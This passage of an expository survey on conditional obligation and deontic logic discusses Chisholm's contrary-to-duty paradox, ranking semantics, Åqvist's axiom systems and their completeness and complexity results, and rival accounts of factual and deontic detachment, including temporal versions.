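Lennart Åqvist proposed that OA is true when O(A/p) is true for some true sentence p. This restores factual detachment, so every fact again becomes an obligation by identity. The proposal also produces conflicting obligations, a problem that does not depend on identity. In the four-world model, the man who stays at home and tells nobody would have an obligation to tell, because O(t/⊤) is true, and an obligation not to tell, because O(¬t/¬h) is true.

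### Where the ranking comes from

The truth condition explains how obligations depend on a ranking, but not why one world ranks above another. Lewis deliberately took no position on where the ranking comes from or what justifies it. He also allowed the ranking to vary from world to world, since what counts as better may depend on the facts.

Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested in 1971 that the best A-worlds are those that most resemble perfect worlds. Lewis doubted this. He observed that a rotting lily may smell worse than a weed, but questioned whether it is any less like a perfect lily. Chisholm's example raises the same difficulty. "Tell only" resembles the best world in one respect, since the man tells his neighbours he is coming, while "neither" resembles it in none. Counting similarities would therefore wrongly rank "tell only" above "neither".

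Another approach derives the ranking from a list of norms. Parent counts one world as at least as good as another if every norm broken in the first is also broken in the second. In Chisholm's case this gives:

| World | Norms broken |
|---|---|
| Help and tell | none |
| Help only | "if you help, tell" |
| Neither | "help" |
| Tell only | "help" and "if you do not help, do not tell" |

"Help and tell" ranks best and "neither" ranks above "tell only", as they should. "Help only" can't be compared with "neither" or "tell only", because it breaks a norm that they don't, and they break one that it doesn't. The norms therefore don't determine its rank, just as the four sentences didn't. Counting violations would put "help only" level with "neither", but this assumes that the two broken norms matter equally.

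A single ranking also has trouble with exceptions. Parent discusses an example by John Horty, in which you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. On the Hansson–Lewis truth condition, these two norms imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. You don't eat with your fingers in any of the best worlds, but you do in all the best worlds where you are served asparagus, so you aren't served asparagus in any of the best worlds. The same reasoning is right for Chisholm's man, who is forbidden to stay at home, but absurd here, since being served asparagus is unusual but not wrong. Parent therefore adds a second ranking of worlds by how normal they are.

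Prakken and Sergot describe a conflict that can't be seen from a ranking alone. Suppose the cottage rules, which have no exceptions, forbid dogs, forbid warning signs, and require a sign if there is a dog. All three rules are true in a ranking that puts "no dog, no sign" first, "dog and sign" second and "dog, no sign" below that. But Prakken and Sergot consider the rules inconsistent on a natural reading, because the ban on signs should still apply after somebody brings a dog. The conflict becomes visible when the ranking is derived from the norms. A dog with a sign breaks two rules, and so does a dog without one, so neither world is better and the obligation to put up a sign no longer holds.

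Yet three of the rules in Belzer's story of the secret have the same form (don't tell Reagan, don't tell Gorbachev, but if you tell Gorbachev, tell Reagan), and most people accept the third rule once you have told Gorbachev. Comparing the broken rules gives no reason to accept it, since telling both men breaks as many rules as telling only Gorbachev. The reason to tell Reagan is a judgement that it is worse for only one leader to know the secret than for both. That judgement has to go into the ranking separately, because it doesn't follow from the form of the rules.

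## Åqvist's systems and the properties of the ranking

Whatever makes one world rank above another, a ranking may or may not compare every pair of worlds, and it may or may not have a best world under every condition. These properties determine which inferences about conditional obligation are valid. Lennart Åqvist reconstructed Hansson's three systems as E, F and G, each stronger than the one before. Parent later added a fourth, F+(CM), which is stronger than F and weaker than G.

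### The language and the axioms of E

Åqvist's language adds two operators, □ and O, to propositional logic. □A, "A is settled", is true when A holds at every world in the model, and O(B/A) has its usual meaning. ◇A, "A is possible", abbreviates ¬□¬A, and P(B/A), "B is permitted given A", abbreviates ¬O(¬B/A). So P(B/A) is true when at least one of the best A-worlds is a B-world. Unlike Hansson's language, Åqvist's can combine facts and obligations in one formula, such as k ∧ O(g/k), "Smith murders Jones, and if he murders him he ought to do it gently".

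System E makes no demands on the ranking at all. It consists of propositional logic, the modal logic S5 for □, and six axioms (↔ means "if and only if"):

| Axiom | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | O(B → C/A) → (O(B/A) → O(C/A)) | Under any one condition, obligations distribute over "if ... then", as in standard deontic logic. |
| Absoluteness | O(B/A) → □O(B/A) | There is one ranking for the whole model, so conditional obligations are the same at every world. |
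| Necessity | □A → O(A/B) | Whatever is settled is obligatory under every condition. |
| Equivalence | □(A ↔ B) → (O(C/A) ↔ O(C/B)) | Conditions that hold at exactly the same worlds give rise to the same obligations. |
| Identity | O(A/A) | Given A, A is obligatory. |
| Shoham's axiom | O(C/A ∧ B) → O(B → C/A) | If C is obligatory given A and B, then given A it is obligatory that if B, then C. |

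The equivalence axiom explains why a conditional obligation becomes unconditional once its condition is settled. If A is settled, A holds at the same worlds as the logical truth ⊤, so O(B/A) is equivalent to O(B/⊤), which is OB.

By Shoham's axiom, O(f/¬r), "if the book is late, the borrower ought to pay", implies O(¬r → f), the first failed translation of the late-book rule. The reverse inference is not valid in E. If it were, the obligation to return the book on time would imply the rule requiring a fine, because that obligation implies O(¬r → f).

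### Optimal and maximal worlds

"The best A-worlds" can mean two things. An A-world is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every A-world, and *maximal* if no A-world is strictly better. Every optimal world is maximal, but a maximal world may not be optimal if the ranking leaves some worlds incomparable.

Suppose someone has promised Jones to meet him and has promised Smith not to meet Jones. Let the model have just two worlds, one where m ("they meet") is true and one where it is false. Each world is at least as good as itself, but neither is at least as good as the other. Both worlds are therefore maximal, but neither is optimal.

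If "best" means maximal, Om and O¬m are both false, so this person may do either. If it means optimal, there are no best worlds. Om is true when every best world contains the meeting, and this holds trivially if there are no best worlds. O¬m is true for the same reason, and so is the claim that this person ought to rob Jones.

Parent lists Hansson, Prakken and Sergot, and John Horty among those who use maximality, and Spohn, Åqvist and Alchourrón among those who use optimality. The two definitions agree whenever the ranking is total, meaning that it compares every pair of worlds.

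### When no world is best

There may be no best world even if every pair of worlds is comparable. Suppose a factory has spilled a chemical into a river. It can remove none of the chemical, half of it, three quarters, seven eighths and so on, but never all of it. The less it leaves behind, the better. So for every world with a spill there is a better one, and none is best. On the Hansson–Lewis truth condition, everything is obligatory given the spill, including removing none of the chemical.

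The usual response is to assume that this does not happen. Lewis called this the *limit assumption*. In its simplest form, *limitedness*, it requires that whenever there are A-worlds, at least one of them is best. F is E plus the axiom that corresponds to limitedness:

◇A → (O(B/A) → P(B/A))

In words, if A is possible, then whatever is obligatory given A is also permitted given A. This rules out conflicting obligations under any possible condition. E allows such conflicts, but if B and ¬B are both obligatory given A, then by distribution, everything is obligatory given A.

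Lewis rejected the limit assumption and changed the truth condition instead. His version, which develops Danielsson's, makes O(B/A) true if either of these holds:

- There are no A-worlds.
- There is a world with both A and B such that every A-world at least as good as it is also a B-world.

Under Lewis's condition, the factory no longer has the absurd obligation to remove nothing. It ought to remove at least half of the chemical, because there is a world where it removes half, and it removes at least half in every world that is as good or better. The same reasoning applies to three quarters, seven eighths and every later fraction in the series. The factory can meet any one of these obligations but not all of them, because however much it removes, it could have removed more.

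The condition also gives a third verdict on the two promises:

| Truth condition | Ought they to meet? | Ought they not to meet? | Is everything obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All maximal worlds | no | no | no |
| All optimal worlds | yes | yes | yes |
| Lewis's condition | yes | yes | no |

Lewis's condition represents the case as a real dilemma, with two conflicting obligations and no further consequences. Parent reports that Lou Goble adopted it for this reason. The cost is that the distribution axiom fails when some worlds are incomparable, since Om and O¬m no longer combine into an obligation to do both. If the ranking is total and transitive, the logic is G, with or without the limit assumption. (Transitive means that if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c.)

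John Burgess, Craig Boutilier and others use another variant. It requires that for every A-world x there is an A-world y, at least as good as x, such that every A-world at least as good as y is a B-world. This also avoids the limit assumption, but, as with maximality, neither meeting nor staying away is obligatory in the case of the two promises.

### Keeping one obligation, using one permission

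The remaining axioms concern what happens to the other obligations when someone complies with one of them or makes use of a permission. F+(CM) adds *cautious monotony* to F:

(O(B/A) ∧ O(C/A)) → O(C/A ∧ B)

Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, explain this as the principle that complying with one obligation leaves the others unchanged. The principle matters for repair norms because they often come in groups. If someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise and ought to pay compensation, then someone who has broken a promise and apologised still ought to pay.

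F does not guarantee this. Consider three worlds in which you have broken a promise:

- In "both", you apologise and pay.
- In "pay only", you pay without apologising.
- In "apologise only", you apologise without paying.

Suppose "both" is better than "pay only", and "pay only" is better than "apologise only", but "both" and "apologise only" are incomparable. The only maximal world is "both", so you ought to apologise and you ought to pay. Once you apologise, "pay only" is no longer in the comparison. Nothing that remains is better than "apologise only", so it becomes maximal too, and you no longer have to pay.

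This ranking is limited, since every set of its worlds has a maximal member. But it violates a stronger form of the limit assumption, *smoothness*, which requires every A-world either to be best or to be worse than some best A-world. The "apologise only" world is neither. Cautious monotony depends on smoothness, but it does not require anyone to make amends twice for the same wrong. If an apology made compensation unnecessary, one of the best worlds would contain an apology without payment, and there would have been no obligation to pay.

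G adds a stronger principle, *rational monotony*, under which using a permission also leaves other obligations unchanged:

(P(B/A) ∧ O(C/A)) → O(C/A ∧ B)

This is the principle that kept the obligation to help in force when it rained. Åqvist's own axiom for G, due to Spohn, is equivalent. It reverses Shoham's axiom when B is permitted given A:

(P(B/A) ∧ O(B → C/A)) → O(C/A ∧ B)

Returning the book late is forbidden, so the restriction to permitted conditions prevents the obligation to pay from following from O(¬r → f), even in G.

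Rational monotony can fail when some worlds are incomparable, as in the ranking that Parent's method derives from Chisholm's norms. There, "help only" cannot be compared with "neither" or "tell only". Suppose the man will not both help and tell. The maximal worlds are then "help only" and "neither". He tells nobody in either world, so he ought not to tell. He is permitted to do exactly one, since he does so in "help only". But if he does exactly one, the remaining worlds are "help only" and "tell only". These are incomparable, so both are maximal, and he is no longer obliged not to tell.

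Accepting G therefore means going beyond Chisholm's four sentences and claiming that a man who helps his neighbours without telling them he is coming can be compared with one who tells them he is coming but does not go.

### Which property yields which system

Van Fraassen (1972), Lewis (1973) and Spohn (1975) proved the first completeness results in this area, all for rankings that satisfy several strong conditions. Parent proved most of the results for Åqvist's systems in a series of papers from 2008 to 2024. Each entry in the table below is the system that proves exactly the formulas true in every model with the given property. "Reflexive" means that each world is at least as good as itself.

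| Property of the ranking | "Best" means maximal | "Best" means optimal |
|---|---|---|
| none, or reflexive, or total | E | E |
| transitive | E | not known |
| limited | F | F |
| limited and transitive | F | G |
| smooth | F+(CM) | F+(CM) |
| smooth and transitive | F+(CM) | G |
| smooth, transitive and total | G | G |
| interval order, in finite models | F+(DR) | F+(DR) |

F+(DR) is F plus *disjunctive rationality*, the principle that if C is obligatory given A or B, then C is obligatory given A or C is obligatory given B. For example, if borrowers ought to pay when they return a book late or damaged, then they ought to pay when they return it late or they ought to pay when they return it damaged.

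Requiring the ranking to be total does not by itself make any more formulas valid, even though incomparable worlds caused most of the problems above. Parent proves this by taking any model that uses optimality and making infinitely many numbered copies of each world. One copy counts as at least as good as another if its original was at least as good or if its number is at least as high. Any two copies are then comparable, but the new model makes the same formulas true. If the original model had no optimal world under some condition, the new one has an endless series of improving copies instead. Incomparability and endless improvement therefore have the same effect on validity, and totality changes which formulas are valid only when combined with smoothness and transitivity.

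The choice between the two senses of "best" matters most for transitivity. Transitivity and limitedness are enough for system G under optimality. Under maximality, transitivity makes no difference unless the ranking is also total. Spohn could therefore dismiss totality as redundant in Hansson's strongest system only because he used optimality.

### Doubts about transitivity

Some philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin's argument, from 1987, concerns an example by Derek Parfit known as the mere addition paradox. It compares three populations:

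- In the *small* population, everyone has a very good life.
- The *enlarged* population adds a second group, whose lives are less good but still worth living.
- The *levelled* population is as large as the enlarged one, and everyone in it is equally well off. The average is slightly higher than in the enlarged population but lower than in the small one.

The enlarged population seems at least as good as the small one, because adding worthwhile lives makes nothing worse. The levelled population seems better than the enlarged one, because it has a higher average and more equality. If betterness is transitive, the levelled population is better than the small one, yet the small one seems better. Repeating the argument leads to Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that some huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Temkin responds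 by rejecting transitivity.

Parent and Benzmüller tested weaker conditions that might replace it:

- **Quasi-transitivity:** "strictly better than" is transitive, though "equally good" need not be.
- **Acyclicity:** no chain of strictly better worlds leads back to its starting point.
- **Suzumura consistency:** no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strictly better step.
- **Interval order:** the ranking is reflexive, and if a is at least as good as b and c is at least as good as d, then a is at least as good as d or c is at least as good as b.

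An interval order allows for differences too small to notice. If nobody cares about a difference of less than £2 in compensation, then £100 is as good as £101 and £101 is as good as £102, but £102 is better than £100.

To test the paradox, Parent and Benzmüller expressed "X is at least as good as Y" as P(X/X ∨ Y), meaning that X is permitted if one of the two is to happen, and then checked the three judgements in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. With optimality, the judgements are inconsistent if the ranking of worlds is transitive or an interval order, but consistent if it is only quasi-transitive or acyclic. With maximality, transitivity produces a contradiction only if the number of worlds is finite. So someone who accepts all three judgements can weaken transitivity instead of abandoning it.

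Weakening transitivity makes little difference in deontic logic. If the best worlds are the maximal ones, requiring the ranking to be quasi-transitive, acyclic or Suzumura consistent does not change which formulas are valid, whether or not the ranking is limited or smooth. This no longer holds if models must be finite. In a finite model, an acyclic ranking is always limited and a transitive one is always smooth, so replacing transitivity with acyclicity can invalidate cautious monotony. This happens with the three worlds involving the apology and the payment, whose ranking is acyclic but not transitive.

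### Finding proofs and countermodels

None of these choices affects the standard contrary-to-duty examples. The four-world model of Chisholm's case has a total and transitive ranking, so his sentences are consistent even in G. A computer can also find such models. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2022) gives a method for E that either proves a formula or produces a countermodel.

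Their method uses *hypersequents*. A sequent lists some sentences to make true and others to make false. A hypersequent puts several sequents side by side, and in a failed proof each describes one world. The proof search considers only parts of the original formula and statements about whether a better world satisfies a given condition, so it always ends.

In the gentle murder case, the premises are O¬k, O(g/k), □(g → k) and k. To find out whether they are contradictory, the method tries to derive a contradiction from them:

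1. It starts with world 1, where k is true.
2. By O(g/k), either g is true at world 1 or there is a better world with a murder. The search tries g.
3. By O¬k, no world with a murder is best overall. So there must be a world 2 that is better than world 1.
4. O¬k applies to world 2 as well, so either k is false there or there is a still better world. The search makes k false.
5. Since g → k is settled, g is also false at world 2.

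No rule requires anything further, and neither world contains a contradiction. This gives a model with a gentle murder at world 1 and no murder at the better world 2, so the premises are consistent.

This does not yet show that Forrester's unwanted conclusion, Ok, fails to follow from the other premises, since O¬k might be what rules it out. So Ciabattoni and colleagues drop O¬k and search for a proof of Ok from O(g/k), □(g → k) and k. The search produces the same two worlds, but now neither is better than the other, so both are best overall. There is no murder at world 2, so Ok is false. Murder is therefore not obligatory in this model, even though it is not forbidden either.

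Parent's survey proves that all four systems are decidable, so a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. The countermodels in that proof can have up to 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the number of parts of the formula. For E, Ciabattoni and colleagues showed that every formula that is not a theorem has a countermodel whose size is at most polynomial in the formula's length.

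Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, extended this to all four systems. The construction starts from a countermodel of any size and keeps one world where the formula is false, plus one world for each statement of obligation or settled fact that is false in the model. Removing the other worlds could make a kept world best when it was not before. To prevent this, the construction adds a better world for each relevant condition and arranges these added worlds to suit the system. In E they may form a cycle, while in F they end in a single chain, which keeps the ranking acyclic. The number of worlds grows at most with the square of the formula's length.

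It follows that deciding whether a formula is a theorem is co-NP-complete in all four systems, as it is in classical propositional logic. For F this question had been open, and the best earlier upper bound was far higher. Rozplokhas also translates the search for a small countermodel into propositional logic, so ordinary satisfiability solvers can carry it out.

Parent and Benzmüller used their Isabelle/HOL version to check the axioms. In under two minutes on an Apple M1 computer, it confirmed 34 formulas and found 40 models and countermodels. The checks verified that each property in question makes the matching axiom valid, but they also showed that the axiom can hold without the property. For instance, cautious monotony can be true in a model that is not smooth because its "if" part is never true there.

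## When a conditional obligation becomes an unconditional one

The axioms of E, F and G determine which conditional obligations follow from others. Someone who has broken a promise needs a different kind of inference, called detachment, to get from "if you break it, you ought to apologise" to "you ought to apologise". In factual detachment, we infer OB from O(B/A) and the fact A. In deontic detachment, we infer OB from O(B/A) and OA.

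As Chisholm's example showed, a logic cannot have both rules without restriction. With h for "he helps his neighbours" and t for "he tells them he is coming", they lead to opposite conclusions:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic detachment | Oh and O(t/h) | Ot: he ought to tell them |
| Factual detachment | ¬h and O(¬t/¬h) | O¬t: he ought not to tell them |

### Why people want both rules

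Without factual detachment, we could never use a conditional norm to work out what someone should do in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the main challenge for logicians who reject the rule, since they must explain the point of a conditional obligation that we can never separate from its condition. Saint Croix and Thomason give an example in which the inference is hard to resist. Two cards lie on the table, and Jones wins money if he picks the face card. If the left card is a queen, he should choose it. As soon as we learn that it is a queen, we conclude that he should choose it.

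Without deontic detachment, people could not plan to do their duty. Suppose employees ought to work on weekdays that are not holidays, and ought to be paid for each day they work. An employer can infer that they ought to be paid for those weekdays, and can set the money aside before anyone works. Similarly, Chisholm's man may need to phone before he sets out. If he could not infer that he ought to phone until he was already helping, it would be too late to phone before leaving.

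Dropping either rule therefore needs a justification. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995) concludes that the omission can't be justified in systems with only factual detachment or in those with only deontic detachment.

### What the ranking of worlds allows

Deontic detachment is valid in the Hansson–Lewis semantics, where O(B/A) is true when all the best A-worlds are B-worlds. Suppose OA and O(B/A) are true, and take any world that is best overall. It is an A-world because OA is true. Since it is best overall, it is also one of the best A-worlds, and these are all B-worlds because O(B/A) is true. So all the best worlds are B-worlds, and OB is true.

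The earlier example of the man who stays at home and tells nobody shows that factual detachment is not valid in general. It holds only when the condition is settled, a rule the Stanford Encyclopedia calls restricted factual detachment.

The restricted rule does not specify when a condition becomes settled. In the four-world model of Chisholm's example, the worlds where the man helps remain in the comparison even after he has missed his chance, so ¬h never becomes settled. A theory of detachment has to explain when to exclude those worlds, and whether the mere fact that he will not help is enough to exclude them.

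### Waiting until the condition is unavoidable

Patricia Greenspan argued in the 1970s that the truth of the condition is not enough to make a conditional obligation unconditional. *The Problem of Conditional Obligation* (DeCew 1978) illustrates her argument with a driver who will get a parking ticket next month. If he gets a ticket, he ought to pay the fine. But it would be wrong to conclude that he ought to pay a fine now, since he may now have an obligation to avoid the ticket. On Greenspan's view, the obligation to pay begins when he can no longer avoid the ticket and ends when he can no longer pay. Her version of factual detachment therefore requires that the agent be unable to alter the condition at the time of the inference.

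A condition can be unalterable before it occurs. In one of DeCew's examples, Smith posts a letter accepting a job and has no way to stop it or cancel the acceptance. He already ought to turn up for work on Monday, even though his employer has not yet received the letter. In another, Jones knows on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday afternoon. Since he can't prevent the rain, he ought to close the windows on Tuesday morning.

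DeCew nevertheless rejects Greenspan's rule, partly because an unalterable condition may not be the only fact that matters. If someone charges a $10 shirt at Macy's, he ought to pay Macy's $10. Once he has charged it, nobody can change that fact, so under Greenspan's rule he has an unconditional obligation to pay. But if he then returns the shirt, he owes nothing.

Her other main objection concerns timing. Suppose Chisholm's man is due at his neighbours' house at three on Wednesday. Before three he can still go, so the rule does not yield an obligation not to tell them he is coming. After three, it is too late either to tell them or to refrain. Greenspan also holds that nobody can be obliged to do what is already settled either way, so the obligation not to tell never becomes unconditional, which avoids a contradiction but means that the contrary-to-duty norm never guides him.

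This objection is weaker if his last chance to go comes before three. If the last train leaves at noon and he is not on it, from noon he ought not to tell them he is coming. But if he can go until the last minute, the obligation comes too late to be of use.

### The best histories still open

Loewer and Belzer combine settledness with a ranking in a system they call 3-D. They rank whole histories, meaning complete courses of events, instead of worlds at a single moment. At any given moment, someone actually ought to do whatever they do in all the best histories still open. The ranking stays the same as events and choices close off histories. The system needs the limit assumption, because there must always be a best history among those that remain.

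In their version of Chisholm's example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and ought to call ahead if she buys one. If she doesn't buy one, she ought not to call to say she is coming. They add an earlier event that makes the visit obligatory, her grandmother's illness:

| What is settled | Best histories still open | What Arabella ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | her grandmother is well, and Arabella either buys a ticket and calls or does neither | she need not buy a ticket |
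| her grandmother is ill | Arabella buys a ticket and calls | buy a ticket and call |
| her grandmother is ill and Arabella has not bought a ticket | Arabella does not call | not call |

When Arabella's grandmother falls ill, deontic detachment yields the obligation to call. After Arabella fails to buy the ticket, factual detachment yields the obligation not to call. The two obligations don't conflict because she has them at different times.

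Loewer and Belzer also have an answer to the problem of the returned shirt. Both of their detachment rules require A to be *ethically sufficient* for B, meaning that once A is settled, no other fact affects whether B is obligatory or forbidden while B is still open. Each rule then has four premises. For factual detachment they are:

1. O(B/A) is true.
2. A is ethically sufficient for B.
3. A is settled.
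4. B is still possible.

Deontic detachment replaces the third premise with the premise that A is currently obligatory. Charging a shirt is not ethically sufficient for an obligation to pay, because returning the shirt affects whether the buyer must pay. Loewer and Belzer apply the same idea to the Riggs case, in which a man murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the grandfather's valid will. The will's validity was a reason to let him inherit, but the murder was also relevant, and the court decided that he should not inherit.

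The philosopher John Searle argued that "Arabella promised to visit" implies "Arabella ought to visit", which would derive an "ought" from an "is". Loewer and Belzer reply that the promise gives her an actual obligation only if no other consideration outweighs it. The claim that none does is itself a value judgement, so the argument needs a further normative premise.

As in Åqvist's systems, whatever is settled counts as obligatory. Once Arabella can no longer buy a ticket, it ought to be the case that she has not bought one. Loewer and Belzer therefore add a backward-looking "ought", which depends on the best histories that were open at an earlier moment. With it, we can still say she ought to have bought the ticket.

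### A different "if"

In 1973, Peter Mott proposed keeping factual detachment without restriction and giving up deontic detachment. On his account, Chisholm's third sentence means that if the man were not to help, it would be the case that he ought not to tell. Such a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the worlds most like ours where its antecedent is true. If the man in fact does not help, the closest such world is our own, so he ought not to tell.

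Deontic detachment fails because its premises concern different worlds. The obligation to help depends on the ideal worlds, while the conditional "if he were to help, he would be obliged to tell" depends on the worlds most like ours in which he helps, and these may not be ideal. The four sentences are therefore consistent and independent, and both conditionals have the same form.

James Tomberlin objected in 1981 that the second sentence reads "it ought to be that if he does go he tells them", so the obligation covers the whole conditional. The man helps in every ideal world, and on this reading, in each of those worlds he would tell if he helped. So he tells in every ideal world, and Ot again conflicts with O¬t.

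The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this objection inconclusive, because "if he helps, he ought to tell" may express the same norm just as well. Giving the third sentence the wider form too would avoid the contradiction, but would probably make that sentence false. The Encyclopedia uses the example of a promise to argue this. In an ideal world, you keep your promise and don't apologise. If you break the promise but the world otherwise stays as close to ideal as possible, you probably still don't apologise.

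DeCew's objection, also from 1981, is more serious. Suppose I will not keep my promise, and I ought to apologise if I don't keep it. It doesn't follow that I ought to apologise, because I can still keep the promise, and then I would have nothing to apologise for. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more extreme example based on gentle murder. If Doe is going to kill his mother, unrestricted factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could easily not kill her.

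Azizah al-Hibri's system also allows factual detachment but not deontic detachment. Loewer and Belzer object that, on her account, Arabella was never obligated to call her grandmother. They think Arabella may well have been obligated until she failed to buy the ticket.

Bonevac, in *Against conditional obligation* (1998), instead uses a defeasible conditional, which supports conclusions that further information can overturn. It is true when its second part holds in all the worlds that are normal for its first part. On this account, factual detachment takes precedence over deontic detachment. For example, from "he ought to help" and "it ought to be that if he helps, he tells", we may provisionally conclude that he ought to tell. If we then learn that he does not help, and that if he doesn't help he ought not to tell, we withdraw that conclusion and infer that he ought not to tell.

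Bonevac's account explains the appeal of both rules without using a special operator for conditional obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia doubts that the account can distinguish a violated obligation from a defeated one, since the obligation to tell disappears when the man stays at home. The account also faces DeCew's objection, because the fact that he will not help takes precedence even while he can still change his mind.

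### Contexts, rules and judgements

Saint Croix and Thomason argue that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems. These include how even an unconditional "ought" depends on which options the speaker treats as open, how "if" affects those options, and how standing rules allow exceptions.

On this account, asserting "he will not go" removes the options in which he goes from the conversation. Later sentences concern only the remaining options, and "he ought not to tell them" is true of those. Factual detachment is therefore not strictly valid, since its conclusion can be false if we hold the options fixed. But it is *pragmatically* valid, meaning its conclusion is true once someone has asserted the premises.

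Saint Croix and Thomason treat standing rules as generics, like "it rains in Seattle", which is true even though some days there are dry. "If you got a bill from the carpet cleaner, you ought to pay it" is true in general, but it doesn't apply if nobody cleaned the carpet. When there is no sign of an exception, we can apply the rule to a particular bill and then use factual detachment. They think this yields the conclusions people wanted from deontic detachment.

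Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, objects that we should be able to accept all of Chisholm's sentences in one situation, without changing the context between them. Won distinguishes three situations. In the first, Jones can still catch a train, so he ought to go and to tell his neighbours he is coming. In the second, he can't get there, so he is no longer obliged to go. In the third, he has a standing duty to help, perhaps because he is a firefighter, but he has missed the last train. He has broken his duty and now ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

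Won considers only the third a true contrary-to-duty case. A theory of it has to meet three requirements: the primary duty still holds and Jones has violated it, a new obligation follows, and his obligations do not pull against each other. Won's trilemma is that each version of the ranking semantics fails one of them:

| Version of the semantics | Violated duty still holds | New obligation follows | No tension |
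|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world need not be among the best | yes | no | yes |
| The actual world is always among the best | no | yes | yes |
| Factual detachment holds, deontic detachment does not | yes | yes | no |

In the first version, factual detachment fails. In the second, everything obligatory is true in the actual world, so nobody can violate an obligation. In the third, the obligations to help and not to tell combine into an obligation to help without telling.

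Won's solution is to distinguish normative rules from normative judgements, although English uses "ought" for both. A rule changes the ranking of worlds, while a fact removes the worlds it rules out without changing the ranking. A judgement tests whether something holds in all the best remaining worlds.

In Chisholm's example, learning that Jones does not go removes the worlds where he helps his neighbours. The best remaining worlds are those where he neither helps them nor tells them he is coming. "He ought not to tell them" is therefore correct as a judgement. "He ought to help" is no longer correct as a judgement, but it still holds as a rule, and Jones has violated it. The logic doesn't combine the two statements because one holds as a judgement and the other only as a rule.

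The dynamic solution meets all three requirements, but it leaves open when a fact should remove worlds. Formally, accepting "Jones does not go" removes every world where he goes, even if he can still catch the train. But Won says that while Jones can still catch it, he ought to go and to tell his neighbours, even though he will not go. To get that result, the dynamic solution still needs a condition of settledness, which keeps those worlds in place until it is settled that he is not going.

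### Preparing to apologise for a promise you can still keep

Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Friday. You can still go, but you have decided not to, and you won't. You would owe your friend a careful written apology, and you only have time to write it before Friday. Ought you to write it now? The relevant options are:

| What you do | Score |
|---|---|
| Help, write no apology | 3 |
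| Help, write an apology you don't need | 2 |
| Break the promise, with an apology ready | 1 |
| Break the promise, with no apology ready | 0 |

If you break your promise to help, you ought to have an apology ready. Mott and Bonevac can infer from this conditional obligation that you ought to write the apology now, because you are not going to help. For Greenspan and for Loewer and Belzer, it is not yet settled whether you will help, so you ought to help and need no apology. Once it is settled that you have broken the promise, it will be too late to write one, so the obligation to prepare never comes into force, as in DeCew's objection about the neighbours.

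Loewer and Belzer discuss a case with this structure. Arabella will not call her grandmother, though she still could, and if she isn't going to call, it would be better not to buy the ticket either. They firmly reject the conclusion that she ought not to buy it.

Philosophers call this disagreement the dispute between actualism and possibilism. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) lists it among fifteen challenges for deontic logic. The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepted, he would never get around to writing it, which would be worse than declining so that someone else could write it.

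Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he could do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he ought to decline, because of what he would actually do if he accepted. They still hold that he ought to both accept and write the review, so they give up the principle that if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. The ranking semantics keeps that principle, so it gives the possibilist answer if the ranking includes every course of action he could take.

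In the case of the promise, possibilists say that you ought to help and not write the apology. Actualists compare what would happen if you wrote the apology with what would happen if you didn't. If you would break the promise either way, they say you ought to write it.

Actualism differs from factual detachment, though. Suppose that writing the apology would ease your conscience enough for you to stay at home, but that without it you would feel guilty and go. You write it and stay at home. Factual detachment still implies that you ought to write it, because you break the promise, but actualism implies that you ought not to, because you would have helped your friend if you hadn't written it.

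Each position has an uncomfortable consequence. Possibilists tell the professor to accept even though everyone will be worse off if he does. Actualists have to say that Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he would otherwise kill her brutally, so his bad intentions are the reason he is obligated to do something terrible. The obligation to apologize is less troubling because you can write the apology and still keep your promise, whereas Doe can't kill his mother gently without murdering her.

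Other people can often prepare for your absence without raising this problem, because Greenspan's condition concerns what a particular agent can change. If your friend's sister knows that you won't come and can't persuade you, your absence is unalterable for her, so she ought to look for another helper today. You can't reason this way about your own absence, because you can still decide to go. Whether you ought to write the apology depends on whether you should plan today by treating your choice on Friday as something you control or as a fact to prepare for.

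## Solutions that add time or action

Whether you should write an apology today depends on what is still possible today, but O(B/A) contains no dates. It also does not distinguish what somebody does from what merely happens. Some logicians have added time to the logic, and others have added action.

### A promise with three dates

Montague (1968) and Chellas (1969) were among the first to combine obligation with time. In the early 1980s, Thomason, Åqvist and Hoepelman, and van Eck developed logics in which obligations change as some outcomes become impossible. Rönnedal (2018) gives a recent version in *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox*.

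Suppose you promise a friend on Monday (t₁) to help her on Friday (t₂), and you always see her on Saturday (t₃). Let k be "you keep your promise" and a "you apologise". Rönnedal's operator R attaches a date to a sentence, so Rt₂k means that you keep your promise on Friday. With the usual dyadic operator, which Rönnedal writes as O[A]B instead of O(B/A), the case becomes:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
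| On Monday, you ought to keep the promise on Friday | Rt₁O(Rt₂k/⊤) |
| On Monday, if you keep it on Friday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday | Rt₁O(Rt₃¬a/Rt₂k) |
| On Monday, if you do not keep it on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday | Rt₁O(Rt₃a/Rt₂¬k) |
| You do not keep it on Friday | Rt₂¬k |

The outer R gives the day the obligation is in force, and the inner R gives the day you are to act.

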